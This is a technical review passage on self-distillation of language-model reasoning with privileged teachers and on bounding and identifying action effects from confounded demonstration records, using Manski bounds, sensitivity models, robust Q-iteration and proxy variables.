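These results mostly come from single training runs, and the competitions have 30 problems each. Hossain and colleagues consider the difference at 1.7 billion parameters inconclusive. The standard method's decline also depends on the amount of training. With 12,800 problems instead of 3,200, it gained 3.7 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.2 at 8 billion. It then matched OASIS at 4 billion and trailed it by one point at 8 billion. OASIS needs no written solutions, but it generated about 16 times as much text as the standard method in the 1.7-billion-parameter runs.

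### Hidden from the input or from the computation

A drone without an airflow sensor lacks the information to work out the wind, so the wind is informationally hidden from it and more computation won't help. The answer to a maths problem is only computationally hidden from a student, because the problem determines the answer. For example, anyone who sees the number 8,633 has all the information needed to find its two prime factors, 89 and 97, though they may not manage it.

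If the solution is a function of the problem, the mutual-information loss from the previous section is zero, because someone who knows $x$ also knows $u$. A student with unlimited computing power could then copy the teacher exactly. Hossain and colleagues note this in an appendix and apply their result to students that can't work the solution out. One way to describe such a student is to let $g(x)$ stand for everything it manages to extract from the problem. It treats problems with the same $g(x)$ alike and learns the teacher's average over them, so the loss that remains is

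$$I\big(a;x\,|\,g(x)\big)$$

The loss is how much the teacher's next token reveals about the problem beyond what the student has worked out. For a yes-or-no question that the student can't settle at all, the loss is $\log 2$, as on the first pull in the two-lever example. It is zero for a student that can settle the question, either because the student is larger or because it has written out more of its working.

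The correspondence is not exact, since a problem usually has several valid solutions. The student can't deduce which one the reference uses, even when the problem contains enough information to determine the answer.

This distinction may explain why the teacher's advantage shrinks. A larger student can solve more problems alone, so the reference solution gives it less new information. But this accounts for only part of the change in Hossain and colleagues' recovery figures. The gap between teacher and student on failed attempts narrowed from 40 points to 17. Of that 23-point change, 13 points came from the student's improvement and 10 from a fall in the teacher's recovery rate. The smaller and larger students also failed on different attempts, and the larger one's failures may have come from harder problems.

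Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, ran a more controlled test. For each model size, they took 50 attempts in which two AI judges had confirmed an error, and changed only whether the model received the solution. The solution raised the recovery rate by 26 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 22.5 at 4 billion and 25.5 at 8 billion, so the advantage did not shrink with model size. This is compatible with computational hiddenness, because a larger model fails on fewer problems but the solution is still hidden from it on the problems where it fails.

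The decline in training gains is harder to explain this way. OASIS gives the teacher no reference solution, and its gains were about as large at 8 billion parameters as at 1.7 billion. This suggests that much of what students learn from these teachers doesn't come from the solution.

### Students that stop checking

In the previous section, an expert who knew which lever gave the reward never switched on the lamp, and neither did its copy. A language model that writes "wait" and rechecks a step is doing the equivalent of switching on the lamp, because it uses tokens to find out something that a teacher with the solution already knows.

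In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 problems that it usually failed. Without help, it got 30% of its answers right and wrote about 13,000 tokens per attempt, including 183 expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "maybe". When given a full solution, it got 98% right and wrote about 1,900 tokens per attempt, including nine such expressions.

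They then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct attempts written without help and another on 800 correct attempts written with the solution. The untrained model scored 55% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. The first copy scored 51% and the second 20%. Every training example had the right answer, so the lower scores came from how the attempts reached it. The two sets of attempts differed in both length and expressed doubt, and this comparison can't separate the effects of those differences.

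Reviews of the field often cite a loss of up to 17%. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reported this figure for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It is the largest relative loss among the five models tested. Qwen3-1.7B's average score on three competitions fell 6.4 percentage points, from 37.2% to 30.8%. The other four models lost between 1% and 10% of their scores.

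Kaur and colleagues also trained the same student with a larger teacher. The student's score rose to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the problem and fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution. Because nothing else differed, this is good evidence that showing the teacher the solution lowered the student's score. The harm appeared when students could write long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, self-distilled students did at least as well as before, but they gained less from longer reasoning than they used to. They also used fewer words associated with checking, backtracking and hedging, though Kaur and colleagues don't claim that this caused the lower scores.

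Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* that some students mentioned "the given solution" in tests, even though they had received only the question.

Kim and colleagues report that self-distillation in chemistry shortened answers and quickly raised scores, so shorter reasoning isn't always worse. They attribute the difference between chemistry and maths to how varied the tasks are. A model has less need to express doubt when new problems closely resemble those in training, and maths tests often contain unfamiliar ones.

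### Effects of the prompt and the loss function

Hossain and colleagues found a gain of 3 points and Kaur and colleagues a loss of 6, although both trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on the same competitions. A likely reason is thinking mode, a prompt setting that makes Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. Hossain and colleagues turned it off for the student model's training attempts and on for the teacher, while Kaur and colleagues had it on for the student. When Kaur and colleagues turned it off for the training attempts of a 4-billion-parameter student, the loss disappeared. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) also reports losses of 8 to 11 points when the student trained in thinking mode and little change otherwise.

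Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) varied the student's and teacher's modes separately in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. The table shows average changes for three sizes of Qwen3, all tested in thinking mode. The untrained models averaged 53.5% in that mode.

| Student's mode in training | Teacher's mode | Teacher sees the solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
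| Thinking | Thinking | Yes | −2.8 |
| Thinking | Non-thinking | Yes | −16.9 |
| Non-thinking | Thinking | Yes | +2.7 |
| Non-thinking | Thinking | No | +1.9 |

Removing the solution changed the result by less than a point, while switching the teacher's thinking mode could change it by 14. When Qiu and Agarwal trained and tested students with thinking mode off, under a teacher with it on, the students did better if the teacher did not see the solution, by 15 points at 4 billion parameters and 9 at 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues measured the divergence between teacher and student at 1.7 billion parameters, and attributed 55% of it to the prompt's thinking-mode setting and 30% to the content of the reference solution.

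The imitation gap doesn't explain these effects, because it concerns only the part of the teacher's behaviour that varies with the hidden solution. The thinking-mode setting is the same for every problem, so the student has nothing to guess and can learn the resulting style completely. The student can also completely learn any habit that the teacher adopts whenever it sees a solution, whatever the solution contains.

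Seeing a solution can change the teacher's behavior in useful ways even when the solution is irrelevant. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem, and the student still improved. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how relevant and irrelevant solutions changed the teacher's token probabilities. When both noticeably changed a token's probability, they did so in the same direction more than 91% of the time. Many of the tokens most often affected were words such as "maybe", "however" and "wait".

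To keep single tokens from dominating the loss, the standard method caps each vocabulary item's contribution to the divergence at 0.05. Only tokens that the teacher favours more than the student does can exceed the cap, and once they do, the loss stops moving the student towards them. Hossain and colleagues found that the cap removed at least 94% of the positive part of the divergence. The result about the teacher's average assumes no cap, so it describes the actual training only loosely.

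With thinking mode off, He and colleagues trained students without a cap and with a cap of one ten-millionth. Without the cap, students moved towards the teacher, wrote less and eventually scored lower. With it, they moved away from the teacher and wrote more, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26% to 50%. Deliberately training that model away from the teacher raised its score to 74%. But the untrained model already scored about 75% in Hossain and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the students largely recovered an ability that turning thinking mode off had disabled.

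### Which kinds of information transfer

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information helps if the student could reconstruct it from what it sees when working alone, as a legged robot infers its load from its own motion. They consider final answers and full solutions poor material and prefer hints, plans, error messages from running code, and critiques of the student's attempt. In one study they cite, a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones beat the reference solution by 5.3 points. In another, where a stronger model taught a weaker one, students scored 71.3% on a general exam when the teacher had step-by-step hints, 63.0% when it had no extra information, and 59.5% when it had the final answer.

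Critiques may help because they show where the student went wrong, which a teacher with only the reference solution often misses. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests, such teachers correctly flagged 13% to 26% of the partial attempts that contained an error, although they could often still reach the right answer from those attempts.

However, Robert and Qader's criterion is a matter of degree. They class the final answer as impossible to reconstruct, but a capable student often works it out. Kaur and colleagues found that the final answer alone did less harm than a full solution, while Li and colleagues found the reverse on average across five models. One of Li and colleagues' students improved as much with wrong answers as with right ones. A plan that helps the teacher doesn't always help the student either. In Du and colleagues' tests, a plan raised the teacher's success rate from 76% to 99%, counting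 a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. The student scored 56%, the same as with a full solution and ten points below the reference score without privileged information. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared full solutions with named strategies, broader descriptions and bare answers, and found that the best choice depended on the task and the size of the student.

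One response is to match the teacher's information to the student's progress. Du and colleagues break each solution into steps and show the teacher only the steps the student has already established and those that follow directly. Their full method, which also gives less weight to feedback that differs sharply from the student's predictions, solved 72.5% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 65.8% for standard self-distillation.

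Another response is to filter the teacher's predictions. A method by Shen and colleagues estimates which predictions come from the solution alone, regardless of the problem, and discounts them. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with both student and teacher in thinking mode. The teacher differed from the student only in seeing the solution, so any gain from training had to come from that. After 100 training steps, students trained with the filter scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models, while students trained by the standard method scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them.

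## Bounding the effect of an action when the context is missing

The treatment records described earlier are consistent with the drug either raising or lowering survival, but they rule out some effects. Half of all patients received the drug and 72.5% of those survived, so at least 36% of all patients would survive if everyone received it. Records that omit the context can thus narrow the range of an action's possible causal effects even when they can't determine the effect exactly, and a learner can use that range.

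### Bounds that need no assumption about the demonstrator

Split the causal effect according to what the demonstrator did:

$$E[r|do(a)] = \sum_u P(u)P(a|u)\,E[r|a,u] \;+\; \sum_u P(u)\big(1-P(a|u)\big)E[r|a,u]$$

The first sum is $E[r\cdot 1(a)]$, where $1(a)$ is 1 if the demonstrator chose $a$ and 0 otherwise. It equals $P(a)E[r|a]$, which the records determine. The second sum covers the cases where the demonstrator did something else, so nobody saw what $a$ would have earned. They make up a share $1-P(a)$ of all cases, and their average reward must lie between the lowest and highest possible rewards, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Hence

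$$E[r\cdot 1(a)] + (1-P(a))\,r_{\min} \;\le\; E[r|do(a)] \;\le\; E[r\cdot 1(a)] + (1-P(a))\,r_{\max}$$

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind around 1990. They hold no matter how strongly the context influenced the demonstrator, as long as the learner meets the same mix of contexts. In the hospital example, the bounds put survival between 36.25% and 86.25% if everyone gets the drug, and between 43% and 93% if nobody does. The true figures, 82.5% and 70%, lie inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap, so the bounds don't show whether the drug improves survival.

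The intervals between the bounds for two actions at the same state always overlap. The lower bound for action $a$ is at most $P(a)r_{\max} + (1-P(a))r_{\min}$, which it reaches if every recorded use of $a$ earned the maximum. The upper bound for another action $b$ is at least $P(b)r_{\min} + (1-P(b))r_{\max}$. Since $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ add up to at most 1, the upper bound for $b$ can't fall below the lower bound for $a$. Without further assumptions, we can therefore never prove from confounded records that one action is better than another.

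The bounds can still prevent a bad decision. In the two-lever example, the expert's records put the reward from either lever between 0.5 and 1 per pull, or 5 and 10 per episode. A learner that guards against the worst case therefore accepts the guaranteed 7 points that the learner with naive estimates turned down, and gains 2 points on average.

### The grid robot's two goals

The grid robot's move left into the red goal shows how wide the range can be. The demonstrator makes this move on 22% of its visits to $[1,4]$, with an average recorded reward of 3.6, so these visits contribute $0.22(3.6) = 0.792$ to the move's expected reward. On the other 78% of visits, the move could have earned anything from −1 to 10. The bounds are therefore $0.792 - 0.78 = 0.012$ and $0.792 + 7.8 = 8.592$, the interval that Zhang and Zavlanos report. The table compares their interval with the formula's for each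 move into a goal.

| Move | Goal | Causal effect | Bounds as published | Bounds recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up from [0,3] | Red | 1.2 | 0.54 to 3.84 | 0.54 to 3.84 |
| Left from [1,4] | Red | 1.2 | 0.012 to 8.592 | 0.012 to 8.592 |
| Right from [3,4] | Green | 3.2 | −0.364 to 4.316 | 1.724 to 4.244 |
| Up from [4,3] | Green | 3.2 | 1.94 to 3.74 | 1.94 to 3.74 |

The published interval for moving right from $[3,4]$ has the same inconsistency as the naive estimate for that move, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. If the robot knows that the reward depends only on which goal it enters, it can combine both intervals for each goal, which leaves 0.54 to 3.84 for red and 1.94 to 3.74 for green. These overlap, so the robot can't tell from the bounds alone which goal is better. If it compares worst cases, it picks green, which is correct here, and if it compares best cases, it picks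 red.

Zhang and Zavlanos obtain their intervals from a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. They imagine that each visit to a state has a type $j$, which specifies the reward $f_j(a)$ that every action would earn on that visit. With four actions and two possible rewards, there are $2^4 = 16$ types. The unknowns are the shares $q_{ij}$ of visits on which the demonstrator took action $i$ and the type was $j$. The programme finds

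$$\max_q \ \text{or}\ \min_q\ \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}\,f_j(a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j:\,f_j(i)=r} q_{ij} = P(r,i)\ \text{ for all } r, i$$

The constraints require the shares to match the recorded frequency of every action and reward. They restrict the reward of $a$ only on visits where the demonstrator took $a$. On all other visits, the programme assigns $a$ the lowest possible reward for the lower bound and the highest for the upper bound. These bounds are the same as those from the formula.

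In this programme, knowing the causal effect of one action can't tighten the interval for another, because a visit's reward under one action doesn't limit its reward under a different one. Zhang and Zavlanos say that it would, but they computed the intervals in the table with such knowledge, setting the reward for all other actions to −1, and the results equal those of the formula without it. Knowing one action's effect helps only if the analyst also knows how the two actions' rewards are related.

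### From single steps to values

By the same reasoning, the true transition probability lies between $P(a|s)P(s'|s,a)$ and $P(a|s)P(s'|s,a) + 1 - P(a|s)$. For the slippery climb from $[0,2]$ towards the red goal, the bounds on the probability of success are 0.102 and 0.882, and the true value is 0.18.

To bound the value of a state, Zhang and Zavlanos search for the rewards and probabilities within these intervals that maximise or minimise a weighted sum of the optimal values. They then add a correction, because the best choice for the sum need not be the best for each state in it. The correction is unnecessary here because the rewards and probabilities for different states and actions can be chosen independently within their intervals, so one choice maximises every state's value at once. Value iteration can find this choice by giving the most valuable next state as much probability as the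 intervals allow, then the second most valuable, and so on.

In the task with uncertain prizes, on a grid without walls, the optimal value from the start lies between −2.95 and 0.98. The true value is −2.21. The misled robot's prediction of −1.97 also lies inside this range, so the bounds would not have shown that it was wrong.

Zhang and Zavlanos use the bounds to speed up learning by trial and error. Their first algorithm is Q-learning, except that whenever an update moves $Q(s,a)$ outside its interval, the algorithm sets it to the nearest endpoint. Their second modifies an optimistic exploration method, which deliberately keeps high estimates for rarely tried actions and always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it wastes many trials on poor options. The modified version lowers any estimate that exceeds the upper bound from the records. In both grid tasks, averaged over ten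 runs, the algorithms approached the optimal value in fewer trials than the same methods without the records. Once the estimates are accurate, the bounds have no effect, so they should not introduce bias.

That argument assumes that averaging out the context leaves an ordinary MDP, which holds in the task with uncertain prizes but not in the one with slippery climbs. Robots that keep trying from $[0,2]$ succeed in 6.1% of their attempts, below the supposed lower bound of 10.2%. That bound implies that the value of persisting is at least −3.27, but the true value is −3.55. The clipped learner would overestimate this value however much experience it gathered. The discrepancy is small on the way to the green goal, where the averaged model gives a value of 2.57 and the true value is 2.41. This may be why the published learning curves don't show it.

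### Limiting the influence of the context

Assumption-free bounds allow for a demonstrator whose choices depend on the context in the most misleading way possible. An analyst who considers this implausible can limit the dependence. The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. A sensitivity model assumes that no context changes the demonstrator's odds by more than a factor $\Gamma \ge 1$:

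$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{P(a|s,u)\,/\,(1-P(a|s,u))}{P(a|s)\,/\,(1-P(a|s))} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no confounding, and as $\Gamma$ grows the bounds approach the assumption-free ones. Zhiqiang Tan introduced this version. A related model by Paul Rosenbaum compares the odds in two contexts. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) cites both but instead trains a single neural network on synthetic problems to produce bounds for new datasets.

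At $[1,4]$, the grid demonstrator moves into the red goal with probability 0.7 in context 0 and 0.22 overall. The corresponding odds are 2.33 and 0.282, a ratio of 8.3, so $\Gamma$ must be at least 8.3. In context 1 the odds are lower than the overall odds by a factor of 2.5, so a $\Gamma$ of 8.3 is large enough for both contexts.

To turn $\Gamma$ into bounds, write the causal effect as a reweighted average of the recorded rewards:

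$$E[r|do(a)] = E\!\left[\frac{P(a)}{P(a|u)}\,r \;\Big|\; a\right]$$

Records from contexts where the demonstrator often chose $a$ are overrepresented, so they get less weight. The weights are unknown, but they average 1 and the sensitivity model keeps them between $P(a) + (1-P(a))/\Gamma$ and $P(a) + \Gamma(1-P(a))$. The lower bound on the causal effect gives the best recorded outcomes as little weight as possible, and the upper bound gives the worst ones as little as possible. For the move into the red goal, the results are:

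| Assumed Γ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 6.10 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 7.34 |
| 8.3 | 0.45 | 7.99 |
| No limit | 0.01 | 8.59 |

An analyst who assumed that $\Gamma$ was 2 would get a much narrower interval that excluded the true value of 1.2. With the correct $\Gamma$, the interval is almost as wide as with no assumption. Sensitivity models are most useful when the demonstrator relied mainly on recorded information.

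### Planning for the worst case

In a problem with several steps, a cautious learner can apply the lower bound at each one. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, build this into fitted Q-iteration, which starts from the last step of the records and works backwards, fitting a regression for $Q$ at each step. Let $Y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ be the usual target of the regression. The robust update replaces its average with

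$$Q(s,a) = \alpha\,E[Y|s,a] + (1-\alpha)\,E\big[Y \,|\, s,a,\ Y \text{ in its lowest } \tfrac{1}{1+\Gamma}\big]$$

where $\alpha = P(a|s) + (1-P(a|s))/\Gamma$. The second average covers only the worst outcomes, such as the worst third if $\Gamma = 2$. Finance calls this quantity conditional value at risk, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) interprets the update as a Bellman equation with a penalty for the worst confounder that $\Gamma$ allows. For the move into the red goal with $\Gamma = 8.3$, the worst 11% of outcomes all earn −1, and the update gives $0.3143(3.6) + 0.6857(-1) = 0.45$, the lower bound in the table.

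The learner has to estimate the threshold where the worst outcomes begin, and errors in it can make all later estimates inaccurate. Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction term that makes small errors in the threshold nearly harmless. In a simulation with 25 state variables and $\Gamma = 15$, the correction cut the mean squared error of the estimated values from 433 to 2.7.

They also simulated a patient who receives one of three treatments at each of five steps. A hidden variable makes the aggressive treatment very good or very bad, and the demonstrator can see which. Always giving the moderate treatment earns 0 on average, and always giving the aggressive one earns −2.5. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration favoured the aggressive treatment and earned −2.34. The robust version earned −2.01 with $\Gamma = 2$ and −1.82 with $\Gamma = 4$, or −1.57 if the state also included the previous step. Always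 giving the moderate treatment would still have done much better.

The method also assumes that the hidden variable is memoryless, meaning that the past gives no information about it beyond what the current state gives. The context in a contextual MDP usually violates this because it is fixed for the whole episode. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give frailty and socioeconomic status as examples, and say that such a context satisfies the assumption only if the recorded state contains good proxies for it. Under some technical conditions, one can detect a violation from the records, because earlier states and actions will then help to predict the next state. If they do, and adding a few past steps to the state doesn't fix this, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their method and recommend measuring more variables or treating the problem as a POMDP.

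Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied the test to intensive care records of sepsis patients. Adding one or two past steps improved predictions at many points in the treatment, but adding more did not, so they included two. As they raised $\Gamma$ from 1 to 2.5, the recommended policy gave fluid alone to fewer patients and vasopressors to more. Nobody tested the policies on patients, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou say the study is not a medical analysis.

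*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that plans for the worst case without requiring a choice of $\Gamma$. When the demonstrator took a different action, the update assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. The paper trains the learner on twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden from it. In the table-tennis game Pong, the learner couldn't see the opponent, and the demonstrator aimed for the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. Shots to the centre therefore looked better in the records than they were. The robust learner outperformed standard deep Q-learning in all twelve games. The method's guarantee assumes that the hidden variable takes a fresh value at every step, which isn't true of an opponent's position. The results suggest that the method can help even where the theory doesn't apply.

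### Disagreement between compatible worlds

Pace and colleagues assume a context that stays fixed through the episode. They measure delphic uncertainty by comparing compatible worlds, meaning those that could have produced the same records. If $w$ is one of these worlds, the variance of a value estimate splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = E_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q|w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w\big(E[Q|w]\big)$$

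The first term contains the randomness of the environment and the uncertainty from limited data. The second is the delphic uncertainty, which grows as the worlds disagree more.

To estimate it, they train several neural networks on the same records with different designs and starting assumptions. Each network infers a distribution over contexts for every recorded episode and uses it to predict the demonstrator's actions and the resulting returns. An ordinary offline learning algorithm then subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance between the networks from its target for each state and action.

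In the hospital's two compatible worlds, survival with the drug is 0.825 and 0.725, a variance of 0.0025 if we weight the worlds equally. Survival without the drug is 0.70 and 0.86, a variance of 0.0064. The naive estimate of survival is 0.135 higher without the drug, but the penalty reverses the choice once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.135/0.0039 \approx 35$. We can't determine the right $\lambda$ from the records, and a different selection of worlds would change the variances, so the penalty, unlike a bound, provides no guarantee.

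Pace and colleagues tested it on records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays, where the task was to prevent circulatory failure by giving fluids and vasopressors. They created hidden contexts by deleting variables from the training data, then used the deleted variables to estimate how well each policy would do. The table shows some of the estimated scores, with margins of error of about one point. Confounding strength here is the largest ratio between the probabilities of an action in two contexts, so its values aren't comparable with $\Gamma$.

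| Deleted variables | Confounding strength | Copying the doctors | Standard offline learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The penalty made little difference when confounding was weak and helped when it was strong. Six clinicians compared the policies' recommendations without knowing their source, and their comparisons also favoured the penalty. However, the estimated scores can correct only for variables that Pace and colleagues themselves deleted, so anything the hospital never recorded could still bias the scores.

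### Using bounds to guide later learning

A learner that can later experiment can use upper bounds from the records to decide what to try first. Bruns-Smith and Zhou tested this in a simulation where the correct $\Gamma$ was 3. Over 250 episodes, a learner that capped its optimistic estimates with robust upper bounds lost less than half as much reward as one that ignored the records. A learner that treated the records as unconfounded lost more than ten times as much as the one that ignored them.

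Another approach changes the rewards. In potential-based shaping, the designer picks a function $\phi(s)$, called the potential, and adds $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ to each reward, so the learner gets an immediate bonus for reaching promising states. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the additions cancel except at the ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

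If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This is true for any such potential and any behaviour of the hidden context, though a poor potential may slow down learning.

The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which the learner doesn't know. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, use an upper bound instead. They apply the assumption-free bound at every step:

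$$\bar V(s) = \max_a\Big[P(a|s)\big(E[r|s,a] + E[\bar V(s')|s,a]\big) + (1-P(a|s))\big(r_{\max} + \max_{s'}\bar V(s')\big)\Big]$$

With several sets of records, they take the lowest bound for each state.

In their example, a walking robot can be stable or unstable, and regaining balance requires a step whose size the learner can't see. The true values are 5.5 when stable and 5.0 when unstable. The values estimated from records of a skilled walker, which can see the required step, are 10 for both states, so a potential based on them gives the learner no reason to stay upright. The estimates from a clumsy walker's records are −42 when stable and −23 when unstable, so a potential based on them would reward losing balance. The upper bounds are 9.5 and 9.0. Both are far too high, but they differ by 0.5, as the true values do, and shaping depends only on differences. This match isn't guaranteed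 in general, because a bound may be looser for some states than for others.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on four grids with hidden wind. In an empty grid, it did no better than shaping with naive values. On grids with lava, the naive values came partly from demonstrators that crossed risky passages only when the air was still, and shaping with those values led the learner into danger. The method based on upper bounds found the best route while losing less reward. The comparison with a learner without shaping is less informative, because that learner's algorithm is designed for rewards between 0 and 1 and these grids include penalties.

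*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* extends the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. The demonstrators had all the sensors, but the learner lacked one or more. Scores are relative to those of a learner without shaping, across 18 combinations of robot and missing sensors.

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 |
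| Shaping with conservative value estimates | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shaping with upper bounds | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Memory, no shaping | 1.93 | 0.89 |

Shaping raised the score of a one-legged hopping robot that couldn't sense the angle of its thigh from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with 3,300 for a robot with all its sensors. The results varied widely between training runs. Shaping also can't replace missing information. A running robot that couldn't sense the angle of its front tip scored about 2,000 with or without shaping, but 7,957 with a memory, presumably because the memory let it infer the angle from its recent motion. Memory raised scores greatly on a few tasks and lowered them on many others, which explains its high mean and low median.

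In continuous problems, any exact action has probability zero, and the learner can't search every possible next state. The method approximates both the probability and the search, so its potentials may not be true upper bounds. These errors can affect how quickly the robot learns, but shaping still preserves the best policy.

### How large should Γ be?

$\Gamma$ describes how the demonstrator responded to something nobody recorded, so it can't be estimated from the records. This is a common objection to sensitivity models. One reply is to calculate how large $\Gamma$ would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The drug looks harmful in the hospital's records, but when $\Gamma$ is above 1.96, the bounds also allow for no effect or a benefit. Statisticians call this threshold the critical value. It measures how fragile the conclusion is, but someone still has to judge whether doctors responded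 that strongly to unrecorded information. In this example they did, because severity multiplied the odds of treatment by 9.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou base that judgement on recorded variables. They leave out one variable at a time and measure how much the predicted odds of each treatment change. If leaving out smoking, for example, changed the odds threefold, and no other recorded variable had a larger effect, an analyst might argue that no hidden variable matters more and set $\Gamma$ to 3. In the sepsis records, 90% of the changes were below a factor of 1.42 and 99% were below 2.48. But the sensitivity model requires $\Gamma$ to hold in every case, so a value that covers 90% of cases doesn't guarantee valid bounds. The argument also fails if the most important variable is missing, as severity is in the hospital's records.

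De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, point out that no theoretical result connects $\Gamma$ values calibrated this way with the true one, even with unlimited data. They use a randomised trial instead. If $\Gamma$ is large enough, the bounds from the records must contain the effect measured in the trial, so any $\Gamma$ whose bounds exclude that effect is too small. Their statistical test allows for chance errors in both datasets. It requires that the treatment have the same average effect in the trial and in the records among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and that the records include the kinds of patients who took part in the trial.

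If a trial in the hospital example found the true gain of 12.5 percentage points, it would rule out every $\Gamma$ below about 3.3. That is enough to reject the conclusion that the drug does harm. But the actual $\Gamma$ is 9, so a trial can rule out values that are too small without confirming that any remaining value is large enough.

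## Recovering the effect of an action from proxies for the context

Bounds only narrow down the effect of an action. Determining it exactly requires assumptions under which only one effect fits the records. The proof by Kausik and colleagues mentioned earlier uses pairs of worlds with identical records, and one such pair shows what is missing for an exact answer.

### Two worlds with the same records

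A hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step, either favourable or unfavourable. Action 1 succeeds if the variable is favourable and fails otherwise. The demonstrator can see the variable. The worlds differ in how often it is favourable and in how the demonstrator responds to it.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable steps | 60% | 40% |
| Demonstrator takes action 1 on favourable steps | 40% | 60% |
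| Demonstrator takes action 1 on unfavourable steps | 60% | 40% |
| Demonstrator takes action 1 overall | 48% | 48% |
| Recorded success rate of action 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate if an agent always takes action 1 | 60% | 40% |

The other action's outcomes also match, so even unlimited records can't show which world produced them. Over ten steps, always taking action 1 succeeds six times on average in one world and four times in the other. (For a small difference like this one, the printed proof assigns the two values to the wrong worlds, but the gap between them is right.)

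The only evidence these records contain about the hidden variable is the action and its outcome. Other variables or other steps of the same episode, if recorded, sometimes provide more evidence. The effect can then become identifiable, meaning that, under the assumptions, the distribution of the recorded data determines it.

### Two signals about one patient

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden context. In the hospital example, severe cases were more likely to get the drug, and the records omitted severity. Suppose the records include a blood test, taken before treatment, that is abnormal in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. An analyst could compare treated and untreated patients with the same test result, then average over the two test results. This gives survival of 74% with the drug and 83% without it. The drug still looks harmful because the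 test measures severity imperfectly, and among patients with the same result, doctors gave the drug more often to the severe cases.

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen showed in 2018 that a second proxy can remove the remaining error. Suppose the records also show who arrived by ambulance, which was true of two thirds of severe cases and a quarter of mild ones. The analyst doesn't need to know any of these percentages. Among treated patients, the records show:

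| Treated patients | Abnormal test | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived by ambulance | 77.6% | 71% |
| Arrived some other way | 68% | 75% |
| All patients, if treated | 50% | ? |

The share of abnormal tests and the survival rate both change linearly with the share of severe cases, so the first two rows determine a line relating survival to abnormal tests. Half of all patients have an abnormal test, and extending the line to that point gives a survival rate of 82.5%, which is the causal effect. The same steps for untreated patients give 70%, which is also correct.

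In matrix form, let $y$ be the test result and $z$ the way the patient arrived, and let capital letters stand for all values of a variable at once. Both proxies depend on the context $u$, so

$$P(Y|a,Z) = P(Y|U)\,P(U|a,Z) \qquad\qquad E[r|a,Z] = E[r|a,U]\,P(U|a,Z)$$

Solving the first equation for $P(U|a,Z)$ and substituting it into the second eliminates the context:

$$E[r|do(a)] = E[r|a,Z]\;P(Y|a,Z)^{-1}\;P(Y)$$

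The records determine every term on the right-hand side. For the drug, the weights are −1.875 for the ambulance group and 2.875 for the other group.

The formula requires the following:

- The way a patient arrives affects survival only through the treatment, and is otherwise related to it only through severity.
- Among equally severe cases, the test result is unrelated to the treatment and to the way the patient arrived.
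- Each proxy has at least as many values as there are contexts, and the matrix has an inverse. With two values each, this means that the share of abnormal tests differs between the two groups of treated patients.

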